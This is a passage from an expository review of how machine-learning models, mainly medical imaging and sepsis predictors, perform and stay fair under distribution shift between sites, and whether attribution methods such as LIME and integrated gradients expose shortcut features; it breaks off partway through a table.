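The comparison took place within one dataset, so the failure it predicts in an emergency department was not observed. The three AUCs are also not quite consistent. If they were all calculated with the same X-rays of patients without the condition, the overall AUC would be the weighted average of the other two, about 0.91. Nobody removed the drains from the images to see whether the predictions changed, so the untreated cases may also have been harder for another reason.

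A model can do worse on a subgroup simply because the cases in it are harder, even if the model uses no shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, for example, tested a hip fracture detector with an AUC of 0.994 that found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones.

### Two versions of a sepsis model

Epic Systems, whose records software many US hospitals use, also supplies a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The first version was a form of logistic regression rather than a neural network, but it is a useful example because the developer's performance figures differed so much from independent ones.

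Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. At Michigan Medicine, the AUC was 0.63. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

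Part of this gap comes from differences in how the model was evaluated, rather than from moving it. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when clinicians intervened. The Michigan researchers used a different definition and removed scores that came after a clinician had already acted. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

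The second version held up much better. It combines many decision trees, and Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems after it came into use:

| Health system | AUC | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | Score at which the model catches 60% of cases | Alerts that are correct at that score |
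|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 38.9% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 44.2% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 71.5% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 60.3% | 35 | 20% |

The first version ran silently on the same patients. It scored between 0.65 and 0.84, lower than the second version at every site, so the improvement cannot be due to easier patients.

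However, each health system had fine-tuned the second version on its own past patients, so this is not strictly OOD generalisation. The evaluation also excluded patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. These patients made up 30.1% of sepsis cases at Michigan. A good AUC also did not make the model ready to use. Emory's threshold of 37 would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan, perhaps far fewer.

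### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

Thailand has about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, which can damage the retina and cause blindness. Google developed a deep learning system to detect this damage in photographs of the eye. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched and interviewed nurses who used the system in 11 clinics, over eight months.

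*Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* describes problems that arose when nurses used the system. Google expected it to be more than 90% accurate and to give a result within ten minutes instead of up to ten weeks. Nurses often took the photographs in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of them because its designers had set it to reject low-quality images. Patients with a rejected image had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day. Slow internet connections added delays, and one nurse recalled screening only ten patients in the first two hours of a morning.

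Rejecting an unfamiliar image may well be the safest response, since it avoids guessing at a diagnosis. But rejections burden patients, and a test that counts only accepted images would not detect that burden. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the researchers later had eye specialists review rejected images before referring anyone.

A neural network that screens for diabetic retinopathy stayed accurate when it moved from the laboratory to ordinary clinics. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, studied 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites in Thailand's screening programme. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases and correctly cleared 95.4% of the other patients, compared with 84.8% and 95.5% for retina specialists who checked the same images. The study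 excluded people if staff could not photograph both eyes, so it provides little evidence about the hardest conditions.

### Wildlife cameras at unfamiliar sites

Conservationists use camera traps, which photograph passing animals automatically, to count species and warn rangers of elephants or poachers. Each camera stays in one place, so a model trained on its photographs can easily learn the scenery along with the animals.

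Fergus (2026), in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, tested four models on 31,131 images from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi. DeepFaune-SSA, a regional model, had never trained on images from these sources. It first finds the animal with a general detector, then passes only that part of the picture to a classifier for African species:

| Model | Correct species |
|---|---|
| DeepFaune-SSA | 90.1% |
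| YOLOv10x, a regional model that finds and names animals in one step | 55.6% |
| YOLO26x, a newer model of the same kind | 54.7% |
| SpeciesNet, a global classifier | 53.0% |

DeepFaune-SSA scored 0.995 out of 1 on its validation images, using a measure that averages over species. It lost some accuracy at the new sites but remained useful. The two YOLO models failed to find any animal in about a quarter of the images. They had been trained on the same regional data as DeepFaune-SSA, so the data alone cannot explain their poor results.

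SpeciesNet usually found the animal but named a species in only 57% of images. In the rest, it mostly gave a broader label, such as the family. When it did name a species, it must have been right about 93% of the time. This caution might not help a ranger who needs to know whether an animal is a rhinoceros, but it is little evidence that the model relied on the wrong features.

Alsini (2026), in *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop*, reviewed 201 studies of AI for camera traps and found that accuracy fell by between six and nearly seventy percentage points on new material. Backgrounds caused much of the loss. One model's accuracy rose from 57% to 95% when researchers cut the animal out of its surroundings. Models trained on images from many places did much better, and a few hundred local images per species usually recovered most of the lost accuracy. *DeepFaune New England* (2025) reported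 97% accuracy on out-of-sample data after training on varied locations, seasons and cameras.

### Everything changes at once

A new site usually differs in its equipment, cases, labels and working habits. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays were taken with portable scanners because the patients were inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's were of outpatients. Zech and colleagues also used software that labelled a Mount Sinai X-ray as pneumonia if the radiologist had mentioned it as a possibility, whereas people labelled Indiana's X-rays by hand. A drop in AUC between such hospitals could come from any of these differences.

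A different mix of patients can change a result even if the model works as before. Suppose a detector finds 90% of pneumonia cases and correctly clears 90% of other patients. At Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate of 34.2%, about 82% of its alarms would be correct. At NIH's rate of 1.2%, only about 10% would be. The disease rate does not affect the AUC, but the severity of the cases does.

Training a second model at the new site helps to separate poor transfer from a harder site. Mount Sinai's network lost 0.085 in AUC when it moved to NIH, but it was only 0.033 behind NIH's own network, which scored 0.750 there. NIH's network lost 0.055 at Mount Sinai but was 0.107 behind the local one. The drop in AUC alone therefore wrongly suggests that Mount Sinai's network transferred worse. The comparison with local models is also imperfect, because Mount Sinai had over ten times as many pneumonia cases to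 train on.

Staff can affect both the inputs and the labels. In a US comparison reported by MDedge, 42.5% of retinal photographs were unusable in primary care, where medical assistants took them, against 14.5% in specialty clinics, which had a trained photographer. With sepsis, the label depends on doctors ordering cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts those orders, it helps produce the label the model predicted. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

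Driving data have similar problems. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) lists 648 crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars between June 2025 and April 2026, along with estimated mileage. Dividing crashes by mileage gives 2.9 crashes per million miles in Phoenix, 7.0 in San Francisco, 7.2 in Los Angeles and 10.2 in Austin. The paper estimates each city's recent mileage from its share of all miles up to December 2025. If Waymo expanded faster in Austin than elsewhere, this method would underestimate its recent mileage there and so overstate the crash rate. The cities' traffic also differs, so Austin's higher rate is weak evidence that the software transfers badly there.

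Comparing the cars with human drivers in the same places would deal with some of these problems. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a study by Kusano and colleagues in which Waymo's rate of crashes with reported injuries was 80% below a human benchmark over 7.1 million miles. Such studies need mileage figures, so they cover only the companies that publish those figures.

### Are the published failures typical?

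The Michigan result became the best known of several evaluations of Epic's first model. External AUCs for that model range from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, so the lowest and highest results, each read alone, would lead to opposite views of it.

Selective testing and publication could make systems look either less or more reliable than they are. Researchers may be more likely to test a system they already distrust, and a surprising failure is easier to publish than a routine success, but developers have little reason to publicise poor results. Many systems never get a proper test. In Alsini's review, 38% of the camera-trap studies reported no evaluation beyond the training data, and that share had not fallen since 2020.

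These studies therefore cannot establish how often installed systems fail. By August 2025, 95 organisations with a total of 731 hospitals were using Epic's second sepsis model. Wong, Currey and colleagues evaluated it at four health systems among them. More than 100 organisations were still using the first model.

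## Studies of fairness under distribution shift

A diagnostic system can keep its overall accuracy at a new hospital and still begin to miss disease more often in women than in men. To find out whether a fair model stays fair, researchers therefore have to measure each group's error rates both where they trained the model and where they deploy it.

### Measuring a fairness gap

The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with a disease whom a model clears. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the disease whom it flags. For a group $a$, true label $Y$ and prediction $\hat Y$,

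$$\mathrm{FNR}_a=P(\hat Y=0\mid Y=1,A=a),\qquad \mathrm{FPR}_a=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=0,A=a)$$

A fairness gap is the difference between two groups in a rate such as the false negative rate (FNR) or the false positive rate (FPR). If a model misses 12% of pneumonia cases in women and 7% in men, its FNR gap is 5 percentage points. A model satisfies equalised odds if its FNR and FPR gaps are both zero. Demographic parity instead requires the model to flag the same share of each group, even if the disease is more common in one.

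Fairness and robustness overlap mathematically because both can be defined as low error in every group. Group distributionally robust optimisation works the same way whether the groups are defined by the background of a bird photo or by a person's sex. If no group's error exceeds 5%, the gap in error between any two groups cannot exceed 5 percentage points.

A smaller gap between groups does not necessarily make a model better. A model that misses 20% of cases in both sexes has no gap, while one that misses 10% in women and 15% in men has a gap of 5 percentage points but misses fewer cases in both. Critics of fairness methods call replacing the second model with the first "levelling down".

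Fairness also requires value judgements that cannot be derived from the data. Someone has to choose which groups to compare and which errors matter more. The choice of groups matters because a model with small gaps by sex and by race can still do badly for Black women. In cancer screening, a missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary second scan, but a hospital with few specialists might worry more about false alarms.

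### Closing the gaps at the training hospital

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, studied six collections of chest X-rays. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from Boston, and tested them on collections from California, Maryland (two), Spain and Vietnam. The networks covered four tasks: detecting an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs or a collapsed lung, and recognising X-rays with no finding. For each task, Yang and colleagues considered four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex and race combined) and six training methods, with 12 settings and three random seeds each:

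| Method | What it does |
|---|---|
| ERM | Minimises the average error |
| ReSample | Reweights the examples to make up for under-represented groups |
| Group DRO | Concentrates on the group with the highest loss |
| DANN | Penalises inner layers that reveal the patient's group |
| CDANN | Does the same, but takes the label into account |
| MA | Averages the network's parameters over the course of training |

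They measured underdiagnosis, the rate at which the model labels sick patients as healthy. For the three diseases, this is the false negative rate (FNR). For "no finding", it is the false positive rate (FPR), because a false positive there is a sick patient labelled healthy.

Networks trained with ERM had gaps of up to 30 points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. To measure how much the networks encoded about demographic groups, Yang and colleagues froze each one and trained a simple classifier to predict the patient's group from its last inner layer. Networks tended to have larger gaps when the classifier predicted the group more accurately. For example, the correlation was 0.82 for age on the "no finding" task and 0.59 for sex on collapsed lungs. This is consistent with the networks using demographic shortcuts, but a network can encode a patient's sex without using it in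 a diagnosis.

Methods designed to remove the shortcuts worked well on new patients from the same hospital. For enlarged hearts, networks trained with ERM had a 20-point gap in false negative rate between the youngest and oldest groups. Group DRO and DANN both produced networks that closed this gap with a similar AUC.

On the "no finding" task, networks with smaller fairness gaps tended to have larger differences in calibration between groups, with correlations from −0.45 to −0.85 depending on the attribute. A model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 30% risk, about 30% have the condition. A doctor who reads the risk score itself, instead of a yes-or-no answer, might therefore prefer a network with a larger fairness gap.

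### Accuracy carried over, but fairness often did not

Networks with a higher overall AUC in Boston also had a higher overall AUC at the other hospitals, for every combination of task and attribute. This is the pattern known as accuracy on the line.

Fairness was much less predictable. Five of the 16 combinations had a negative correlation between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere, so the networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair at other hospitals. Three more had a positive correlation below 0.5. In the other eight, fairness carried over moderately or well, so a test at the training hospital still has some value. The correlations ranged from −0.50, for collapsed lungs by sex and race, to 0.98, for fluid around the lungs by age. Only MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, the Californian collection, record race, so the results for race must rest on a single new site.

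One network shows how a gap can appear. Yang and colleagues trained it on CheXpert to recognise X-rays with no finding, then tested it on MIMIC-CXR. The gap between women and men went from −0.1 points, which was not statistically significant, to 3.2 points. They break such changes down as follows:

$$\text{new gap}=\text{old gap}+\text{change for women}-\text{change for men}$$

The share of sick patients whom the network declared healthy rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men. (These figures give a new gap of 3.0 points instead of 3.2, perhaps because of rounding.) The equation is true by definition, so it shows who was affected but not why.

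A similar problem occurs outside imaging. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* (2025) transferred models that predict prolonged opioid use to patients of the US Veterans Health Administration. Differences in AUC between subgroups grew, and they persisted after retraining.

### Choosing a model that will be fair elsewhere

A developer usually has to choose a model before seeing any data from the hospitals that will use it. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for making this choice from in-distribution data. They considered only networks whose AUC was close to that of the best ERM network. For 42 combinations of hospital, task and attribute, they compared each rule's choice with that of an oracle, which picked the fairest network using data from the new hospital.

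Choosing the network whose inner layers encoded the least information about the patient's group led, on average, to smaller fairness gaps out of distribution than choosing the network with the smallest gap in-distribution. Among the training methods, DANN, which is designed to remove this information, did best.

This gives some support to the single-cause argument, since reducing reliance on one kind of unwanted feature seems to help models stay fair after a shift. The published p-value for the comparison of rules, about 10⁻⁹⁴, makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The test can't produce a value that small from 42 results per rule, so Yang and colleagues seem to have applied it to their 1,000 random resamples of those results. The 42 results are also not independent, because many involve the same hospitals and patients.

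### Which kinds of fairness survive a change in prevalence?

Some fairness criteria are guaranteed to hold under certain shifts. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, consider a disease that becomes more common in one group while sick and healthy members of each group look the same as before. They prove that a fixed model's FNR, FPR and AUC within each group stay the same, so a model that satisfied equalised odds before the shift still does afterwards.

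Demographic parity does not survive in the same way. If $\pi_a$ is the disease rate in group $a$, the model flags this share of the group:

$$\pi_a(1-\mathrm{FNR}_a)+(1-\pi_a)\,\mathrm{FPR}_a$$

Suppose a model has a false negative rate and a false positive rate of 10% in each of two groups. When 20% of each group has the disease, the model flags 26% of each, which satisfies demographic parity. If the disease rate rises to 40% in the second group and the error rates stay the same, the model flags 42% of that group and still 26% of the first. A flagged person in the second group is then also more likely to have the disease than a flagged person in the first. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a model better than guessing cannot satisfy demographic parity both before and after such a change, unless the groups' disease rates change in a particular proportion.

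The theorem implies that a change in prevalence alone cannot explain why differences in AUC grew among the opioid patients, although the study attributes these differences to the higher rate of prolonged use among veterans. A change in prevalence could explain the new gaps in the chest X-ray results only if the decision threshold also changed. Yang and colleagues did choose a separate threshold for each dataset, by maximising a score that depends on how common the disease is. Some of the unfairness at new hospitals may therefore have come from moving the threshold.

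### Testing what has changed

A developer with some labelled data from the new site can check which parts of the distribution have shifted. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, developed a procedure for this:

1. Draw a simple causal diagram. For skin disease, a patient's age and sex affect both the condition and the photograph, and the condition affects the photograph.
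2. For each variable, reweight the data so that its causes have the same distribution at both sites.
3. Test whether the variable's average still differs between the sites. If it does, the site itself affects that variable.

The reweighting matters because the variables are linked. If one clinic has older patients than another, it will see more age-related conditions, even if patients of the same age are equally likely to have them at both clinics.

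Schrouff and colleagues applied the procedure to a network that identifies skin conditions. They trained it on 12,024 cases from an online dermatology service in two US states and tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups rose from 1.05 to 12.86 points. The tests showed that everything in the diagram had shifted. The Colombian patients were older, three conditions differed in frequency even after adjusting for age and sex, and the photographs differed too. Equalised odds is certain to carry over only if patients of the same group with the same condition have the same distribution of inputs at both sites, and here they did not.

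In a second example, Schrouff and colleagues trained a model on general intensive-care units to predict which patients would stay longer than three days, and tested it on cardiac units of the same medical centre. They then adjusted its predictions to equalise error rates across age groups in the general units. The adjustment reduced the difference in accuracy between age groups from about 7 points to 0.8 in those units, but increased it to 11.4 in the cardiac units, where the equalised-odds gap also rose from 5 to 16 points.

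The tests are better at finding shifts than at ruling them out. A small sample can miss a real change, the procedure compares only averages, and its conclusions depend on a diagram that someone drew by hand. It also can't test unrecorded variables. In the intensive-care example, the model and the tests both lacked the reason for admission, which Schrouff and colleagues consider a main influence on all the other variables.

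### Should a network hide the patient's group?

Yang and colleagues' results seem to recommend removing as much demographic information as possible. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, argue against this as a goal. If a network's inner layers look the same for every group, the network must flag the same share of each, which is demographic parity. As in the earlier example of two hospitals, differing disease rates then force errors. For two groups with disease rates $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ and overall error rates $e_0$ and $e_1$,

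$$e_0+e_1\ge|\pi_0-\pi_1|$$

Suppose 10% of women and 40% of men have a disease, and a model flags 25% of each group. The model must then miss the disease in at least 15% of all men and wrongly flag at least 15% of all women.

The alternative is to make the inner layers alike only among people with the same label, so that sick women look like sick men and healthy women like healthy men. This guarantees equalised odds and allows disease rates to differ. Parikh and colleagues compared both approaches on five datasets in table form and two chest X-ray tasks, after removing half of the positive examples from one group. The table gives results for one dataset of each kind:

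| Data and training | AUC for the task | AUC for recovering the group | Difference in share flagged | Equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch (table), ERM | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Dutch, groups alike overall | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Dutch, groups alike within each label | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Fluid in the lungs (X-ray), ERM | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Fluid in the lungs, groups alike overall | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
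| Fluid in the lungs, groups alike within each label | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

On the Dutch data, hiding the group severely worsened both accuracy and equalised odds. The equalised-odds gap also grew on three of the other four tabular datasets. But on both X-ray tasks, the same approach roughly halved the gap with little loss of AUC, which agrees with Yang and colleagues' findings for DANN.

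Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier attempts succeeded because they did not remove all the information. The X-ray results fit this explanation, since a classifier could still recover the patient's sex with an AUC of 0.62. ERM had encoded far more about sex than the diagnosis needed, and removing the excess helped. If the explanation is right, a developer would want a network that encodes only as much about sex as accurate diagnosis requires, which is harder to specify than a network that encodes nothing about it.

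Matching groups within each label also has drawbacks. It widened the calibration gap between groups on both X-ray tasks. It can also hide real medical differences. If sick women tend to have milder disease than sick men, the network has to represent mild cases in women and severe cases in men as if they were the same. The theory covers changes in prevalence, but the experiments did not include a new hospital, so they can't show which approach would be fairer at one.

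### Is the model at fault, or the threshold?

A model typically gives each image a score and flags it if the score reaches a threshold. If every score in one group is a little higher, the model ranks that group's patients just as well but flags more of them. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether gaps between groups come from the ranking or the threshold. The study trained 117 simple classifiers on the outputs of nine existing image networks, each classifier with a single threshold for all patients.

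| Hospital | Classifiers with a significant race difference in AUC | Classifiers with a significant race difference in FPR | Median difference in FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0 of 117 | 107 of 117 | 12 points |
| CheXpert | 0 of 117 | 54 of 117 | 6 points |

In MIMIC-CXR, groups with fewer false alarms usually also had more missed findings, as one would expect if their scores were lower overall. Among patients without the finding who were under 40, the median classifier flagged 13% of Hispanic or Latino patients and 28% of White patients. Among patients under 40 who had the finding, it detected it in only 50% of Hispanic or Latino patients, compared with 70% of White patients.

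When data from the hospitals were pooled, 40 of the 117 classifiers had a significant difference in AUC between races, although none did within either hospital. The pooled result was misleading because the racial groups came from the hospitals in different proportions, so a difference between hospitals could look like one between races.

Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that developers check the threshold for each group before retraining a model. Their other results support this advice. Training the image networks on racially balanced data did not remove the gaps, and even a network with random parameters produced them. Demographic shortcuts could still be involved, because a classifier that used race as a cue might raise or lower a whole group's scores in this way.

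The study doesn't show that the ranking was equally good for every group. In MIMIC-CXR, the median race difference in AUC was 0.060, and a typical test could detect only differences above about 0.082. Lotfinia and colleagues also did not try separate thresholds. These could give two patients with the same score different answers because of their race, which some people would consider unfair in itself. A threshold that equalises errors at one hospital also may not do so at another.

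### Adding generated images

Another remedy is to generate X-rays or photographs of patients who are rare in the training data. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model to turn random noise into realistic medical images. They generated equal numbers of images from each group, keeping each disease as common as before, and trained a classifier on the real and generated images together.

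For chest X-rays, they trained both models on CheXpert and tested the classifier on the NIH collection. Using generated images raised the average AUC over five conditions by 5.2% and reduced the difference in AUC between the sexes by 44.6%. These are relative changes, so an AUC of 0.80 would become about 0.84.

The gains were larger for skin disease. Ktena and colleagues limited one sex to at most 100 training images and tested the classifier on Australian patients. Adding generated images raised the share of high-risk cancers detected by a relative 63.5% and made the gap between the sexes 7.5 times smaller. However, the test was favourable because the sex that was rare in training was common in the test data, so better results for that group counted heavily in the total. The diffusion model had also learned from unlabelled Australian images, which makes this domain adaptation. The X-ray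 experiment is closer to what a developer faces when the new hospital is unknown.

In *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance* (2026), two networks trained on generated X-rays had AUC differences of 0.013 and 0.014 between racial groups, compared with 0.030 to 0.075 for networks trained on real X-rays.

Generated images can also introduce errors. Ktena and colleagues warn that a diffusion model may draw a condition wrongly in a group that is rare in its training data, and a classifier would then confidently learn the mistake. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) describes one safeguard, which is to discard generated X-rays that are low quality or don't match the requested findings, age, sex and race.

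The X-ray results for generated images all concern AUC, and Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant race differences in AUC within a hospital. A smaller difference in AUC does not guarantee a smaller difference in missed diagnoses, so a hospital would still have to compare error rates at the threshold it intends to use.

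## Experiments on whether explanations reveal shortcuts

Developers often learn that a model relies on a shortcut only when it fails in a new setting. Explanations could reveal the shortcut earlier. If a developer could see that a pneumonia detector responds to the metal token rather than the lungs, they could correct it without data from a second hospital. To do so, they would have to find the suspicious feature, confirm that the model's predictions depend on it, and remove that dependence. A method that helps with one of these tasks may not help with the others.

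### How attribution methods work

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains a prediction by deleting parts of the input and watching how the output changes. For an image, LIME first divides the picture into pieces of similar pixels. It then makes many copies with random pieces greyed out, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple additive model $g$ to the results:

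$$\min_{g}\;\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g)$$

Here $f(z)$ is the model's output for the altered copy $z$, and $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros that shows which pieces are visible. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for copies closer to the original image $x$. The penalty $\Omega(g)$ keeps the explanation short, usually by limiting the number of pieces it can include.

Suppose an X-ray shows a cloudy patch and a metal token, and a detector gives these outputs:

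| Still visible | Predicted probability of pneumonia |
|---|---|
| Patch and token | 90% |
| Token only | 80% |
| Patch only | 30% |
| Neither | 20% |

An additive model fits these numbers exactly. It starts at 20% and adds 60 percentage points for the token and 10 for the patch, so LIME would attribute most of the prediction to the token.

LIME needs only the model's outputs. Gradient methods use the network's internals to compute how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. This can understate an input's importance when the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit, although the output would be 0 if $x$ were 0.

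Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_{0}^{1}\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in output. The attributions always add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline.

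Reasonable attribution methods can still give different answers. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs rise from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to the input that reached 1, while another method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could change, splits the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective". They prove that integrated gradients is the only method of its type with certain desirable properties, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs depend on choosing in advance the type of method and the path along which the inputs change.

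Each method also misses some features that a model may use. Ribeiro and colleagues note that LIME could not explain a model that labels sepia photographs as "retro", because no single part of the image contains the tint. Integrated gradients assigns zero to any pixel that equals its baseline, so with a black baseline it would never highlight a black border, even if the network relied on one.

### Wolves in the snow

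In the best-known demonstration that explanations expose shortcuts, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier. They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier then predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture.

They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions. Two were wrong: a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations:

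| Response | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, but the test was easy. Both mistakes already suggested that the classifier was relying on snow, and almost half the students had noticed this without the explanations. The students had all taken a graduate course in machine learning, and there was no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations.

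A second experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues is closer to ordinary practice because nobody planted the shortcut. They trained a classifier to distinguish posts in an atheism newsgroup from posts in a Christianity newsgroup. It was right on 94.0% of held-out posts, but LIME highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those came from the atheism newsgroup.

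To measure the harm, they collected 819 web pages on each subject. The classifier was right on only 57.3% of them, compared with 69.0% for a version trained after researchers had removed many such words. On the original test set, the cleaned version scored lower, at 88.6%. Online workers who compared explanations of the two classifiers were good at picking the one that generalised better, whereas a developer relying on test accuracy would have picked the wrong one.

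### Confirming a shortcut in COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, many researchers trained networks to detect COVID-19 using positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another. Any difference between the sources then predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this design with 408 positive X-rays, mostly from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative ones from the US National Institutes of Health.

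The networks did well on held-out X-rays from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Attribution maps suggested why, as they sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted the edges of the image, arrows added for publication, and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side.

A highlighted marker is only a possible shortcut, so DeGrave and colleagues tested whether the networks used it. They swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and found that a marker typical of positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19. The swap had a significantly larger effect than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, which suggests that the networks used differences in how patients were positioned. These experiments confirm that the networks used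 the cues, but the researchers had to suspect the cues before they could test them, and they did so by looking at the maps.

DeGrave and colleagues also tested other explanations for the lost performance. Simpler models lost as much. The original networks also lost as much when the Spanish X-rays counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so a difference in labelling is unlikely to be the cause.

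They warn that a test at another hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. For example, the difference in patient positioning existed in the Spanish data too. They conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the remaining half came from shortcuts. For instance, they showed that networks can recognise a patient's sex in both datasets, but not that the COVID-19 detectors used it.

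An attribution map is hard to interpret without experiments of this kind. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, the maps highlight the lower lungs, but also breathing tubes, heart-monitor wires and annotations. The study describes the highlighting of these objects and annotations only as "possibly representing reliance" on shortcuts.

### Can people find a shortcut they have not been told about?

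In these demonstrations, the researchers either planted the shortcut or had good reason to expect one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the harder case, in which the person using the explanation doesn't know about the shortcut. They trained networks to estimate age from X-rays of hands, grade arthritis from X-rays of knees, and name dog breeds. In each task they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background to the training images of a single class.

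They checked whether each network had learned the shortcut by adding the signal to images that the network had placed in other classes. If more than 85% of those images switched to the class associated with the signal, they counted the network as relying on the signal. In the normal networks they used for comparison, fewer than 10% switched for every signal and class.

With the right answer known, they could score attribution maps by how closely they resembled a map that highlights only the tag. On this scale 1 is a perfect match, and two unrelated images score close to 0:

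| Task and method | Network relies on the tag | Network ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Hand age, plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Hand age, integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee arthritis, plain gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Knee arthritis, integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dog breeds, plain gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dog breeds, integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but almost as much when the network ignored it. For dog breeds, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better in the network that did not use it. Such a map would give a developer little basis for deciding whether the network had a problem. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, a diffuse signal much like LIME's sepia tint.

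A developer who doesn't know about the tag may also inspect only images without it, and no map can highlight something that isn't in the image. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of normal and shortcut-reliant networks on such images, and concluded that the methods gave no clear warning. Their results are less decisive than this conclusion suggests, because for three of the four attribution methods the two networks' maps were only weakly similar. But a developer normally couldn't see this difference, having just one network and no sound copy to compare it with.

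They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. Others saw TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines with examples, or a ranking of the most influential training images. The table gives median ratings:

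| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, after a warning |
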